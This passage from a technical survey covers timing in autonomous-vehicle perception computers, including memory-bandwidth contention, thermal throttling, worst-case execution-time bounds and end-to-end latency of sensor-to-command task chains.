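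The weights of conventional perception networks take up little memory. The three networks in the MLPerf Automotive benchmark have 14, 40 and 45 million parameters, which total less than 0.4 GB at 32 bits each. Their activations, the intermediate results between layers, can be much larger. All three use ResNet-50, a standard image-processing network, whose first layer produces 64 values for every 2 × 2 block of pixels. For a 3840 × 2160 image, this output takes up 531 MB at 32 bits per value, more than nine times the size of the smallest network's weights. Software can often combine layers so that some of this data never reaches main memory, and it can reuse the memory once the next layer has finished.

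Language-based models also store data for each token they have processed. Zhang and Ma calculated that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, every thousand tokens of context adds only about 1% to the data read per new token.

### Smaller numbers and smaller images

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the space for the weights and the time to read them. The rounding can reduce accuracy, and Shojaei and colleagues expect this to limit the use of quantisation in cars. Their benchmark requires two of its networks to keep at least 99.9% of their full-precision accuracy. For BEVFormer, a network that combines six camera images, the minimum is 99%, because published low-precision versions had fallen short of 99.9%.

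Carmakers can recover some of the loss by retraining the network with rounded weights, but the benchmark's main division doesn't allow this retraining. The loss can also be larger on rare or difficult objects than the average score shows. Shojaei and colleagues plan to score these objects separately in future versions of the benchmark.

Smaller images reduce the arithmetic and the activations but leave the weights unchanged. A 2-billion-parameter network with 16-bit weights needs at least 14.7 ms per pass on the chip above, whatever the image size. Small images also make distant objects harder to detect, as Weng and Yun found with traffic lights.

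Cropping an image doesn't always save work either. Faster R-CNN first enlarges small images until the shorter side is 800 pixels or the longer side is 1,333. Liu, Shin and colleagues give a formula for this resizing, which also rounds both sides up to a multiple of 32. Under the formula, a full frame of 1280 × 720 pixels becomes 1344 × 768, while a crop of 500 × 300 pixels, 16% of the original area, becomes 1344 × 800. The detector therefore does 4% more work on the crop than on the whole frame. The same crop would cut the segmentation network's work by 84%, because that network doesn't resize its input.

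### Dividing the GPU and limiting memory traffic

Reserving part of the GPU for each network can make inference times more regular. Each network no longer waits for another's kernels, but it runs on fewer processing units, and some of these go unused when that network is idle. All networks still share the memory. On the DGX Spark, halving the number of GPU units available to a language model shortened the median time of CPU tasks by only 9% and slowed text generation by 14%. Halving the GPU's clock speed shortened the median CPU task time by 7% and roughly halved the speed of text generation.

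*MemGuard* (Yun, Yao and colleagues, 2013) limits memory bandwidth by giving each CPU core a budget of memory accesses per period. A core that uses up its budget must wait for the next period. Ali and Yun applied a similar idea to protect GPU kernels, slowing memory-intensive CPU programs while a kernel runs.

A CPU job that needs 8 GB per second of memory bandwidth for 10 ms will take about 20 ms under a strict limit of 4 GB per second, even when no other program needs the bandwidth. The limit shortens the protected network's worst-case inference time but lengthens the average running time of everything else.

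Some of the bandwidth also goes to waste. When Zhang and Ma reduced the GPU's memory traffic by 1 GB per second, the CPU gained only 0.4 to 0.57 GB per second.

### Ripple

MemGuard relies on hardware counters that show how much memory traffic each core causes. The DGX Spark has no such counters for its shared memory, so Zhang and Ma built a scheduler, Ripple, that works without them. Its calculation uses the fact that the amount of data a language model reads per layer is known in advance. Ripple also records when each CPU job starts and finishes, and from this learns how much GPU traffic delays it:

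finishing time = time without interference + κ × GPU traffic

Here κ is the delay per gigabyte the GPU moves. If D is the job's deadline and a is its expected time without interference plus a safety margin, the GPU may move at most (D − a)/κ gigabytes while the job runs.

If a CPU job has a 70 ms deadline and takes 40 ms alone, a 5 ms margin leaves 25 ms for slowdown caused by the GPU's memory traffic. With a κ of 2.5 ms per gigabyte, the GPU may then move 10 GB. An 8-billion-parameter language model reads 15.2 GB for each token, so it can't finish a token within that limit. It can run 25 of its 36 layers, at 0.386 GB each, and then pause. Without the limit, the model would read at about 210 GB per second and the CPU job would take 84 ms.

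Ripple releases this allowance gradually while the job runs. If several CPU jobs are active, the smallest remaining allowance determines how many layers the GPU may run next. The scheduler updates κ and a after each job, so it can adjust when other programs start or the chip lowers its clock speed.

Zhang and Ma tested Ripple with four combinations of CPU tasks and models. They set deadlines for the main CPU tasks at 1.1 to 2 times the tasks' normal 99th-percentile time. Ripple was the only method that kept deadline misses below 2% for every CPU task at every setting. Pausing the models whenever a CPU job started led to 85% misses for the worst-affected task in one test, because the models stopped only after finishing their current pass, which takes about 70 ms for a token and 285 ms for an image.

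With this protection, Ripple generated text in that test at about 90% of the rate that simple pausing allowed. The GPU was idle only 5% of the time with the longest deadlines, but shorter deadlines increased its idle time. The scheduler also occupies one of the CPU's ten fast cores.

Ripple's 2% limit on missed deadlines is too weak for the most critical tasks in a car. It applies to windows of 100 seconds, or 1,000 runs of a 10 Hz task. This is a (20, 1000) rule in the earlier notation, and it would allow 20 consecutive misses, or two seconds without a result on time. Ripple also protects only CPU tasks. It gives urgent GPU work priority over other GPU work but does not restrict the CPU. That is reasonable on the DGX Spark, where the GPU usually gets the bandwidth it needs, but may not be on a chip like the one Ali and Yun tested.

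### Measuring the slowest frames

MLPerf Automotive, the benchmark from Shojaei and colleagues, reports the 99.9th-percentile latency of one network at a time. It has two types of test. In "single stream", the computer receives each image as soon as it has finished the previous one. In "constant stream", images arrive at a fixed rate of 12 per second for BEVFormer and 15 per second for the other two networks.

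Only the constant-stream test shows how one slow image delays those behind it. Suppose a network normally takes 50 ms per image, receives 12 images a second and has to process every one. If one image takes 200 ms, the next four have latencies of 167, 133, 100 and 67 ms before the system catches up. A single-stream test would record only one slow result.

Shojaei and colleagues require 6,636 runs for a single stream and 100,000 for a constant stream. Only about seven of the single-stream runs lie above the 99.9th percentile, compared with 100 of the constant-stream runs. At 12 images a second, the constant-stream test takes 2.3 hours.

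The tests draw on small sets of 128 or 256 images, so each image is processed many times. If one image in 128 is unusually slow, it accounts for 0.8% of the runs, enough to determine the 99.9th percentile by itself. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the set includes a very crowded street.

The first round, version 0.5, took place in July 2025 and was still the latest listed on the benchmark's website in June 2026. Two organisations submitted nine results, three for each network. Seven used the benchmark's own unoptimised software, and the systems included ordinary development servers as well as a car computer. None was in the category for production-ready car computers with full safety features. The entries are too few and too different to show much about which chip has the shortest tail latency. Only one of the nine results came from a constant-stream test. Each test runs a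 single network, so none measured the delays that arise when several networks compete for the same GPU and memory.

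## How heat slows the onboard computer

A crowded scene or a burst of memory traffic delays some frames, but heat can slow every frame for minutes. Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat. When the chip gets too hot, the computer lowers the chip's clock speed to protect it. This thermal throttling makes the neural networks take longer to run.

### From power to temperature

A simple model describes how a chip heats up:

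dT/dt = (T_air + R·P − T) / τ

T is the chip's temperature, T_air is the surrounding air temperature, and P is the power the chip draws. The thermal resistance R is how many degrees hotter than the air the chip eventually becomes for each watt it draws. Better cooling lowers R. The time constant τ is R times the heat capacity, so a heavier heat sink with the same R slows the heating but doesn't lower the final temperature.

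Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, used this model to simulate a robot's computer in a sealed enclosure. The chip draws 5 W when idle and 25 W at full load, R is 2 °C per watt, and τ is 30 seconds. The chip throttles at 90 °C, which cuts its power by 40%, and returns to full speed once it cools to 85 °C. The table applies these values to an idle chip that suddenly gets a full load.

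| Air temperature | Final temperature at full speed | Time to reach 90 °C | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 75 °C | Never | Full speed throughout |
| 41 °C | 91 °C | 111 s | Slow for 9 s, fast for 54 s, and so on |
| 45 °C | 95 °C | 62 s | Slow for 12 s, fast for 21 s, and so on |
| 55 °C | 105 °C | 29 s | Slow until the load drops |

In 55 °C air, the chip settles at 85 °C even when throttled, so it never cools enough to speed up again. In the two-minute simulations, a robot that always ran its largest detector went as long as 12.5 seconds without an on-time detection in 45 °C air, and as long as 91 seconds in 55 °C air.

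Roy and colleagues chose these values themselves, but they also measured an Apple laptop under continuous load. The model fitted the laptop's heating to within 1 °C, with a τ of 20 seconds and an R of 2.8 °C per watt for the largest detector. Fans kept the laptop from throttling, so the measurement supports only the heating part of the model.

Lowering a chip's clock speed cools it efficiently because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, and the power used for switching is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. For example, reducing the clock speed by 20% and the voltage by 10% cuts that power by about 35%.

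### An 85 ms network on a hot chip

Suppose a network takes 85 ms at full clock speed and has a 100 ms deadline. If the network is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed, its inference time is inversely proportional to the clock speed. When heat forces the chip down to 80% of full speed, inference takes 85 / 0.8 = 106 ms, and every frame is late until the chip cools.

The deadline allows a clock cut of at most 15%. The cut can be larger if the network spends part of its time waiting for memory and the memory keeps its speed. If only 50 of the 85 ms depend on the GPU clock, a 20% cut gives 50 / 0.8 + 35 = 97.5 ms, which is just within the deadline.

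A delay of 6 ms per frame can accumulate. If frames arrive every 100 ms and the software processes all of them, it falls another 6 ms behind with each frame and is about 3.5 seconds behind after a minute. Skipping outdated frames prevents this backlog, but each result still misses its deadline. If the car discards late results, it gets no new ones until the chip cools. An (m, K) rule can't be met during this time unless it allows every run to be late.

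### ThermE: an embedded GPU in a hot chamber

In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) measured throttling on a Jetson AGX Orin that ran an 8-billion-parameter language model for 150 minutes in a chamber at 48 °C. The GPU and CPU kept their normal clock speeds until the chip was close to its temperature limit. After 22.25 minutes, at 98.56 °C, the GPU clock fell by 6.7%, and a minute and a half later the CPU clock fell by 3.5%. Further cuts followed, and the clocks recovered only after a restart.

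The heat slowed prompt processing, the first stage of text generation, much more than the generation of later tokens. From minute 45 onwards, the model took 2.43 times as long as before to produce its first token, but only 1.11 times as long for each later one. Prompt processing needs a lot of arithmetic, while the speed of generating later tokens depends mainly on memory bandwidth. A compute-bound camera network is more like the first stage, although the time to the first token also includes CPU work and any waiting.

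At 65 °C, with a larger model and the fan at 60%, the standard clock control first throttled after 63 seconds. Lu and colleagues' own controller, ThermE, forecasts temperatures and adjusts the clocks and the amount of work. It throttled sooner, after 30 seconds, but only 5.7% of requests missed their latency targets, compared with 31.4% under the standard control. The time to first throttling is therefore a poor measure of how well a system copes with heat.

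They then ran ThermE in a car boot for three hours. The chip settled near 96 °C, with the GPU at about 40% of its full clock speed. Latency fluctuated but did not climb during the run. The table shows how long the 85 ms network would take at the clock speeds in the paper, assuming it is fully compute-bound.

| Situation | GPU clock | Inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 85 ms |
| First cut in the 48 °C chamber | 93% | 91 ms |
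| Largest cut that Lu and colleagues expect from NVIDIA's thermal protection | 50% | 170 ms |
| Three-hour run in a car boot | About 40% | About 213 ms |

The CPU and GPU also heat each other because they share a heat sink. When only the CPU was working, the GPU warmed by 0.72 °C for each degree the CPU gained. A planner that keeps the CPU busy can therefore bring the GPU closer to throttling, and the effect lasts until the heat dissipates.

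### Sustained tests of vision networks

Language models load a chip differently from camera networks, so the 22 minutes don't apply directly to driving. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 chamber test by Krišlauks and colleagues, who put an AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C. The board throttled under an artificial stress test, with the GPU at 95.6 °C. A YOLOv8 object detector used about half as much power and stayed below the limit. A car running several networks at once would probably come closer to the stress test than a single detector does.

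A network's number format also affects how much it heats the computer. In *Decoder-Free Distillation for Quantized Image Restoration* (2026), 16-bit and 32-bit versions of an image-restoration network quickly overheated a Jetson Orin, while a quantised version ran cooler and kept higher clock speeds. Quantisation can therefore save more time in a long run than in a short one.

None of these tests ran a complete set of driving networks on an Orin or its successor, Thor, so it remains uncertain how soon a production perception system would throttle.

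Production cars may not throttle in the same way as these development boards. According to NVIDIA's *Thermal Management*, a guide for its car computers, safety builds of the software don't support hardware-based throttling. The guide also covers thermal shutdown, so an overheated computer could switch off if nothing else reduces the load in time, which is worse than a late result. In *Max ambient temperature for Orin AGX Dev Kit 60W*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes a Jetson that crashed at 48 °C without throttling first. This is only one report, and the reply suggested that other factors, such as power consumption, could have contributed.

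### Temperatures inside a car

*GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks* (Zou, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives −40 to 50 °C as the range of outdoor temperatures for cars. Parts of the car get much hotter. Lin and colleagues put the maximum outside the passenger cabin at 105 °C. Lu and colleagues give 61 to 80 °C for a car boot in direct sun, although the study they cite is about cabin air in parked cars.

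Hardware limits are hard to compare with these figures because some apply to the chip and others to the module's surface. NVIDIA specifies an operating range of 0 to 45 °C for its DRIVE AGX Orin developer computer. The allowed surface temperature of a Jetson AGX Orin module is −25 to 80 °C, according to the forum thread *Operating temperature*. The smaller Orin NX allows chip temperatures from −25 to 99 °C. It won't start at −40 °C, according to a reply in *Power-On Feasibility of Jetson Orin NX at –40°C Ambient Temperature*, so a car in a very cold climate may have to warm its computer before driving.

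The heating model gives the highest power a chip can sustain without throttling:

P_max = (T_limit − T_air) / R

With a 90 °C limit and an R of 2 °C per watt, the chip can sustain 32.5 W in 25 °C air, 12.5 W at 65 °C and 5 W at 80 °C. To run at 25 W in 65 °C air, it would need an R of 1 °C per watt. In 105 °C air, no fan or heat sink could keep the chip below 90 °C, because the air is already hotter than that.

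Lin and colleagues recommended placing the computer in the air-conditioned cabin. They estimated that a 1 kW computer would warm the cabin by 10 °C in a minute without extra cooling. They also assumed that a car's air conditioner uses 77 W to remove the heat from every 100 W of computing. For an electric Chevrolet Bolt with one CPU and three GPUs, the computer alone reduced driving range by 6%, and map storage and cooling raised the loss to 11.5%.

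These estimates date from 2018, and newer computers do far more computation per watt. At the same ratio of cooling power to computing power, the 200 W that NVIDIA specifies for the DRIVE AGX Orin system would need another 154 W for cooling. Liquid cooling, which Waymo uses, can carry heat away from the chip more effectively than air, but the car must still expel that heat.

### Running slower on purpose

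An engineer can avoid throttling by choosing a power mode (a preset limit on power and clock speeds) that the cooling can sustain. The industrial version of the AGX Orin can run at 15 to 75 W, according to NVIDIA's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI*. The fastest mode, MAXN, may be unsuitable for driving. A reply in the forum thread *Thermal Throttling Issue on Orin NX 16GB (JP 6.2 Super Mode)* describes it as experimental and advises against it for prolonged heavy workloads.

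In ThermE's tests, one slower setting reduced power by 36% and more than doubled the time before the chip neared its throttling temperature, but each token took 17% longer. For a car, a predictable slowdown may be better than full speed followed by a sudden drop in speed, provided the network still meets its deadline at the slower setting.

Other methods adjust the clocks continuously. In *Lotus* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a small network learned by trial and error to set the CPU and GPU clocks for two-stage object detectors. It adjusted them at the start of each image and again after the first stage had determined how many regions the second stage had to examine. It could then raise the clock speeds for a crowded image and lower them for an empty one to reduce heat.

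The table shows results from a Jetson Orin Nano processing recorded driving images in a 25 °C room without external cooling. zTT is an earlier learned controller that sets the clock speeds once per image.

| Detector | Clock control | Average | Standard deviation | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Default | 435 ms | 140 ms | 51.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | zTT | 364 ms | 86 ms | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Lotus | 343 ms | 69 ms | 66.5% |
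| Mask R-CNN | Default | 444 ms | 148 ms | 59.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | zTT | 408 ms | 112 ms | 87.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | Lotus | 389 ms | 89 ms | 95.2% |

Lotus made the detectors faster and their timing more regular, but a third of the Faster R-CNN results were still late. Its controller ran on a separate desktop GPU, so a car would need a different setup. These detectors are now old, but the idea of setting the processor's clock speed after the software has determined how much work an image needs is still useful.

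Roy and colleagues switch to a smaller detector instead of adjusting the clock speed. When the deadline was 25% longer than the largest detector's median time, a simple method that switched after a slow frame missed only 1% of deadlines in 55 °C air, although the chip was throttling 36% of the time. The smaller detectors still finished on time at the reduced clock speed. A method that forecast the temperature prevented throttling altogether, but it used the largest detector less often and lost some accuracy. With a deadline this loose, forecasting brought little benefit.

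### ThermalGuardian: faults when the clock changes

Changing clock speeds may also expose software faults. Zou and colleagues built a tool, ThermalGuardian, to look for them in the software that runs networks in Apollo and Autoware. It calculates an imaginary GPU temperature over time and sets the real clock speed to match. Above 40 °C, the formula is

f = f_base × (1 − 0.15 × (T − 40) / 50)

The clock is therefore 7.5% slower at 65 °C and 15% slower at 90 °C, where the 85 ms network would take exactly 100 ms. Below 40 °C the clock runs faster, by up to 5% at −40 °C.

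The tool altered networks from the two driving systems and compared their outputs with those from ordinary desktop software. In 24 hours it found 18 software crashes and three faults that produced invalid numbers. Developers confirmed 15 of the 21. With the temperature simulation switched off, the tool found only two crashes.

Zou and colleagues linked 11 of the faults to temperature, including two caused by latency. In one of those two, an operation ran so slowly that the system terminated it for exceeding a time limit, so the car would get no result rather than a late one.

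The evidence on heat is indirect, because the tests used a desktop RTX 4090D with a simulated temperature. The formula also lowers the clock speed gradually starting at 40 °C, whereas the Orin in ThermE's chamber kept its normal speed until about 98 °C. The crashes are worth fixing whatever their exact cause, but some of the explanations are doubtful. Zou and colleagues attribute the invalid numbers to arithmetic that can't finish within a clock cycle at low speed, but a slower clock makes each cycle longer.

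### Why short tests miss throttling

Many benchmarks deliberately exclude the effects of heat. *PowerTrain* (2024), a study of neural network training on Jetson boards, set the fan to maximum and fixed the clock speeds to avoid throttling. This makes the results repeatable, but they apply only to a well-cooled computer.

In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language model for 30 minutes at a time in a room at about 20 °C. On a Raspberry Pi's CPU, throttling began after 14 to 17 minutes, so a ten-minute test would have missed it, and eventually cut the speed by about 24%. A Jetson Orin Nano stayed at or below 65 °C throughout, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on a hot day. In Roy and colleagues' model, a chip in 25 °C air does not throttle however long the test lasts.

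A test of a car's computer should therefore reproduce the conditions that cause throttling:

- The computer sits in its production enclosure, with the production fan or liquid cooling, in the hottest air it will meet in the car.
- It runs all its networks and CPU tasks together, in the power mode and with the clock control that the car will use.
- It starts hot, as it would after hours in a sunny car park, and runs until temperatures, clock speeds and latency have all settled. ThermE's chamber test needed more than 20 minutes just to reach the first clock cut.
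- Engineers record the latency of every frame alongside temperature, power and clock speed, and report the longest run of missed deadlines.

At 10 frames a second, five minutes of throttling can make 3,000 results in a row late, but over a one-hour test that is a miss rate of only about 8%.

Cooling also gets worse as dust collects and fans wear out. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, a simple temperature rule prevented throttling on the original chip but allowed it up to 29% of the time when R was 20% higher. Engineers can check for this by repeating the test with the fan slowed down.

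## Worst-case bounds for one network and for the whole chain

The RSS proof described earlier holds only if the car always reacts within a fixed time. Testing alone can't establish this, because a later frame may take longer than any frame tested. Engineers therefore look for an upper bound, first on the time each computation takes (its worst-case execution time, or WCET) and then on the time for the whole path from sensor to command.

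### Three ways to bound inference time

| Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | A proven bound | The model of the hardware is complete and correct |
| Longest measurement plus a margin | An estimate of the worst case | The tests came close to the worst case |
| Extreme-value statistics | A limit and the probability of exceeding it | The tests match real driving, and slow frames occur independently |

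Static analysis finds an upper bound on a program's running time without running it. A tool traces every path through the code, works out how often each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to calculate the longest time each piece of code can take. The bound is the time the slowest path takes. Many neural networks suit the path and loop analysis well because they do the same arithmetic in the same order for every image.

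Worst-case bounds are hard to establish for GPUs because their makers don't publish how the chips schedule waiting work. Researchers have had to infer the rules from experiments, as Jang, Jeong and colleagues point out in *R-TOD* (2020). A bound based on inferred rules fails if one of them is wrong or a driver update changes it. *GCAPS* (2024) presents what its authors believe is the first formal worst-case analysis of the default time-sharing on NVIDIA's embedded GPUs. Such an analysis shows how long a job may have to wait for others, but it needs a bound on each job's own running time.

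A neural network's execution time can vary widely even when its code has no branches or variable loops. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), which applies aviation software rules to neural networks, generated GPU code of this kind. Over ten runs, the first layer always took between 323 and 327 microseconds, but the whole network took between 16 and 54 ms. Only the hardware could account for this variation.

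The usual alternative is to run the network many times and add a margin to the longest time. Nobody can tell from the measurements alone whether the margin is big enough. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) ran one fixed workload three times on the same board, with 100,000 frames per run. The slowest frame in each run took 124, 133 and 169 ms, respectively. Adding 20% to the 124 ms result would have set the limit at 149 ms, which is 20 ms too low for the slowest run.

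Extreme-value statistics replaces the guessed margin with a calculation. Engineers split a long test into blocks, keep the slowest frame from each block and fit a curve to these maxima. One common choice is the Gumbel distribution. For small probabilities p, it gives the limit that a block exceeds with probability p as

x = μ + β ln(1/p)

where μ is the most common block maximum and β describes how widely the maxima spread. Suppose each block has 1,000 frames, μ is 120 ms and β is 5 ms. The limit that one block in a million exceeds is then 120 + 5 × 13.8 = 189 ms. At 10 frames a second, the car would exceed it about once in 28,000 hours of driving. If β were really 7 ms, the limit would be 217 ms.

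The calculation fails if conditions on the road differ from those in the test. On the board that Que and colleagues used, a run that began straight after other work missed its deadline on 0.67% of frames, compared with 0.07% after a clean start. A curve fitted to the clean runs would have predicted far too few missed deadlines. Heat causes a similar problem, because a hot chip slows thousands of frames in a row. The method also can't account for a cause of delay that never occurred during the test.

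### FALCON: counting clock cycles

Que and colleagues ran their network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, instead of a GPU. The network turns images from six cameras into a 3D map of free and occupied space around the car, and it runs on a small FPGA board, the AMD Kria KR260. A circuit that always performs the same steps takes the same number of clock cycles each time, so its computing time is that number divided by the clock frequency.

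The researchers chose FlashOcc, a network that does the same amount of work for every image. A ready-made accelerator on the FPGA could run all but two of its operations, which project image features onto a map seen from above and enlarge that map. The CPU could have run both in software, but with irregular timing, so the researchers designed circuits for them.

The cameras are fixed to the car, so the list that links image points to map cells never changes. It has 302,558 entries, and processing them takes about 0.93 million cycles, or 4.7 ms at 200 MHz. The enlargement runs twice per frame and takes 3.4 ms each time, which brings the total for both operations to 11.6 ms per frame.

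These 11.6 ms are the only part of the inference time with an analytical bound, and they exclude the time to fetch data from memory. With memory access included, the projection takes a median of 52.5 ms. When the researchers deliberately overloaded the memory, the projection's slowest run took 88.7 ms. They have only measurements for the rest of the network, and a longer test could produce a higher maximum.

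To compare platforms, they ran ResNet-50 for 100,000 frames on each and divided the longest time by the median.

| Platform | Longest time divided by median |
|---|---|
| KR260, one ResNet-50 run per frame | Up to 1.5 |
| KR260, six runs per frame | 2.0 |
| RTX 4090 desktop GPU with no other work | 2.75 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 1.1 to 4.4, depending on power mode and run |
| L4 data-centre GPU, worst run | 23.6 |

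Every frame used the same input, so image content can't explain these differences. However, the comparison favours the KR260. It ran nothing else, while the L4 was part of a shared cluster, and the desktop and data-centre GPUs used a more precise number format. Que and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a GPU configured for real-time use would be a fairer comparison.

A computer with a low ratio can still be slow. The KR260 takes about 1.3 seconds for a typical frame, while the slowest of 2,000 frames through the full FlashOcc network took 57.5 ms on an A100 data-centre GPU.

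### The watchdog

FALCON also has a watchdog, a program that checks each frame against a 100 ms deadline. If the new map isn't ready, the watchdog publishes the previous one, shifted to allow for the car's movement and marked as stale. In three runs of 100,000 frames, every frame had an output no later than 10.2 ms after the deadline. The delay occurs because the watchdog's timer runs on the CPU and sometimes fires late. A hardware timer would avoid this, but the researchers haven't built one.

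These runs replaced the real network with a proxy workload of six ResNet-50 runs per frame, which took a median of 95.5 ms. Without the watchdog, between 0.027% and 0.152% of the proxy frames were late, which is roughly one late frame every one to six minutes at 10 frames a second.

The full pipeline takes about 1.3 seconds per frame. This figure is a sum of separate measurements, because the researchers have not yet run all the stages together as one design. With a 100 ms deadline, the watchdog could publish ten maps a second, but at least twelve of every thirteen would be stale.

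Que and colleagues also measured how stale maps affect the network's ability to label pedestrians. With fresh maps, the network correctly labelled 14.8% of the space that pedestrians occupied. The figure fell to 11.6% with maps half a second old and to 8.1% with maps one second old. Late frames were rare in the proxy runs, so the researchers estimate an average loss of only 0.003 percentage points, assuming that late frames are no more common at dangerous moments than at others. They say that even 14.8% is far too low for a braking system.

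The watchdog limits how long the planner waits for a map, but not how old the map's information is. If several frames in a row are late, it keeps shifting the same old map, which won't show a pedestrian who has appeared in the meantime. A car would also need a limit on consecutive stale maps and a safe action to take when it reaches that limit.

### Reaction time and data age of a chain

Even a perfect bound on each network's running time wouldn't bound the car's reaction time, because results also wait between stages. Researchers therefore model the path from sensor to command as a chain of tasks and calculate its maximum reaction time and maximum data age. To compare the two, they measure data age from the sensor reading until the last moment a command based on it is in force.

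Suppose a single task takes a reading every 100 ms and issues a command 60 ms later. If an event occurs just after the reading at 0 ms, the task first detects it in the reading at 100 ms and issues a command in response at 160 ms. Until then, the car still uses the command based on the reading at 0 ms. Both measures are therefore 160 ms.

Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age* that the two are equal for almost any chain and scheduling method once the first data have passed through, so engineers need to calculate only one. Some papers count data age only until the command is first issued, which would give 60 ms in this example.

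### Waiting between unsynchronised stages

Car software often runs each task at its own fixed period, and the task reads whatever input is newest. If new data arrive just after a task has read its input, they must wait for its next run. That run is due at most one period T later and finishes within the task's response time R, which is the longest time from when a run is due until it finishes, including any wait for the processor. Each stage can therefore delay the data by up to T + R, and the whole chain by up to

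maximum reaction time ≤ Σ (Tᵢ + Rᵢ)

This bound comes from *Period Optimization for Hard Real-time Distributed Automotive Systems* (Davare, Zhu and colleagues, 2007). The table shows the bound for a chain of four stages.

| Stage | Period | Response time | Period + response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image conversion | 33 ms | 12 ms | 45 ms |
| Detection and tracking | 100 ms | 70 ms | 170 ms |
| Prediction and planning | 100 ms | 45 ms | 145 ms |
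| Control | 10 ms | 5 ms | 15 ms |
| Total | 243 ms | 132 ms | 375 ms |

The response times add up to 132 ms, and the other 243 ms is waiting time. Making detection twice as fast would lower the bound by only 35 ms.

The formula assumes that every wait is as long as possible at the same time, which may never happen. On a single processor, engineers can often calculate a tighter bound from the tasks' periods and priorities. Suppose one task runs every 20 ms and passes data to another that runs every 50 ms, and both start at time zero. Their start times always differ by a multiple of 10 ms, so the longest gap between a start of the first task and the next start of the second is 40 ms. If the first task also has priority, the second can't read its input until the first has finished, so the first task's response time adds nothing to the delay. Kloda, Bertout and Sorel (2020) used this kind of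 reasoning in *Latency upper bound for data chains of real-time periodic tasks*. Their bounds were within 10% of the exact worst case on average in tests based on a car-industry benchmark.

Simulating the chain with every task at its slowest can miss the worst case, because a task that finishes early can make the reaction time longer. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* gives an example where an unrelated task finishes early and frees the processor. The last task in the chain then starts sooner, just before its new input is ready, so it reads the old input and does not read the new data until its next run. This raises the maximum reaction time from 8 to 12 time units.

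The paper's remedy is to fix in advance which run of each task reads which output. This lowered the maximum reaction time by 9 to 12% on average. *Schedulable Job-Level Dependencies for Cause-Effect Chains via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) deals with such links in chains with a limit on data age. The bounds it relies on assume that a task either always takes the same time or holds back its output until its worst-case execution time has passed.

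### Triggering and synchronisation

The simplest way to remove the waiting is to have each stage trigger the next. In the four-stage example, the detector can't process a frame every 33 ms. If the chain processes every third frame instead, an event may wait up to 100 ms for the next processed frame, and its data then take at most 132 ms to pass through the stages. The bound falls from 375 to 232 ms without faster hardware, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2 m in the time saved.

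Kloda and colleagues explain that triggering requires synchronisation between tasks, which can cause deadlocks or leave an urgent task waiting for a less urgent one. This complicates safety certification, so manufacturers may prefer independent periodic tasks even though these waste time.

Engineers can also keep the fixed periods and shift the start times so that each stage starts just after the previous one is guaranteed to have finished. In the example, detection would start 12 ms after every third frame, planning 70 ms after detection starts, and control 45 ms after planning starts. The bound is again 232 ms.

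In *Optimal Task Phasing for End-To-End Latency*, Günzel and Becker (2025) calculated the start times that minimize end-to-end latency in chains where each task publishes its result only at the end of its period. Publishing this way makes timing very regular, but if a task takes 5 ms and runs every 50 ms, its result is delayed by 45 ms. In an emergency-braking chain with periods of 10, 50, 10 and 50 ms, shifting the start times reduced the worst-case latency from 210 to 170 ms. For chains of 50 tasks, the median reduction was 28%.

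Shifted start times work only while the clocks agree, and a chain that crosses several computers with separate clocks can drift out of alignment. Günzel, Chen and colleagues (2021) developed a timing analysis for such chains.

### R-TOD and the hidden queue

Queues can add more delay than unsynchronised stages. Jang and colleagues found that the object detector YOLOv3 delivered a result every 163 ms on a Jetson AGX Xavier, but an object took an average of 1,070 ms to appear in the results, a delay that could not be inferred from the frame rate.

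The main cause was a queue of four images in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. The camera captured images much faster than the detector could process them, one every 33 ms, so the queue was always full. Every image waited about four detection cycles, calculated as 546 to 643 ms and confirmed by measurement. The detector then processed each image in a three-stage pipeline, which took more than two further cycles.

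They made three changes, one after another:

| Change | Average delay afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1,070 ms |
| Take a new image only when the detector needs one | 383 ms |
| Fetch the image as late as possible in each cycle | 310 ms |
| Keep the CPU stages from running alongside the GPU | 261 ms |

The last change lowered latency by reducing competition for memory, but it slightly lengthened the detection cycle, which reduced throughput a little. None of the changes altered the network or reduced its accuracy. The average delay fell by 76% and the 99th-percentile delay by 67%.

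The detector and the board are now old, but a queue can still add a long delay. In the four-stage example, a full queue of four images in front of the detector would add at least 300 ms to the bound.

R-TOD also gives formulas for the worst-case delay, and the measured delays stayed within the predicted ranges. The formulas use measured running times and a limit of 30 detected objects, so they are only as reliable as those inputs.

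### Timing analysis for ROS 2

Many research vehicles, including those that run Autoware, use ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software. Its default scheduler, called an executor, lists the tasks that are ready and runs them all before it checks for new ones. An urgent task that becomes ready just after the check must wait for the whole list, including the least important task. If a task comes due twice during that time, it runs only once.

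Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, made small changes to a newer executor so that it picks the most urgent task each time one finishes. Standard scheduling theory then applies. A task's worst-case response time is the sum of three parts:

- its own running time
- the longest less urgent task, which may have just started and can't be interrupted
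- all the more urgent tasks that may come due in the meantime.

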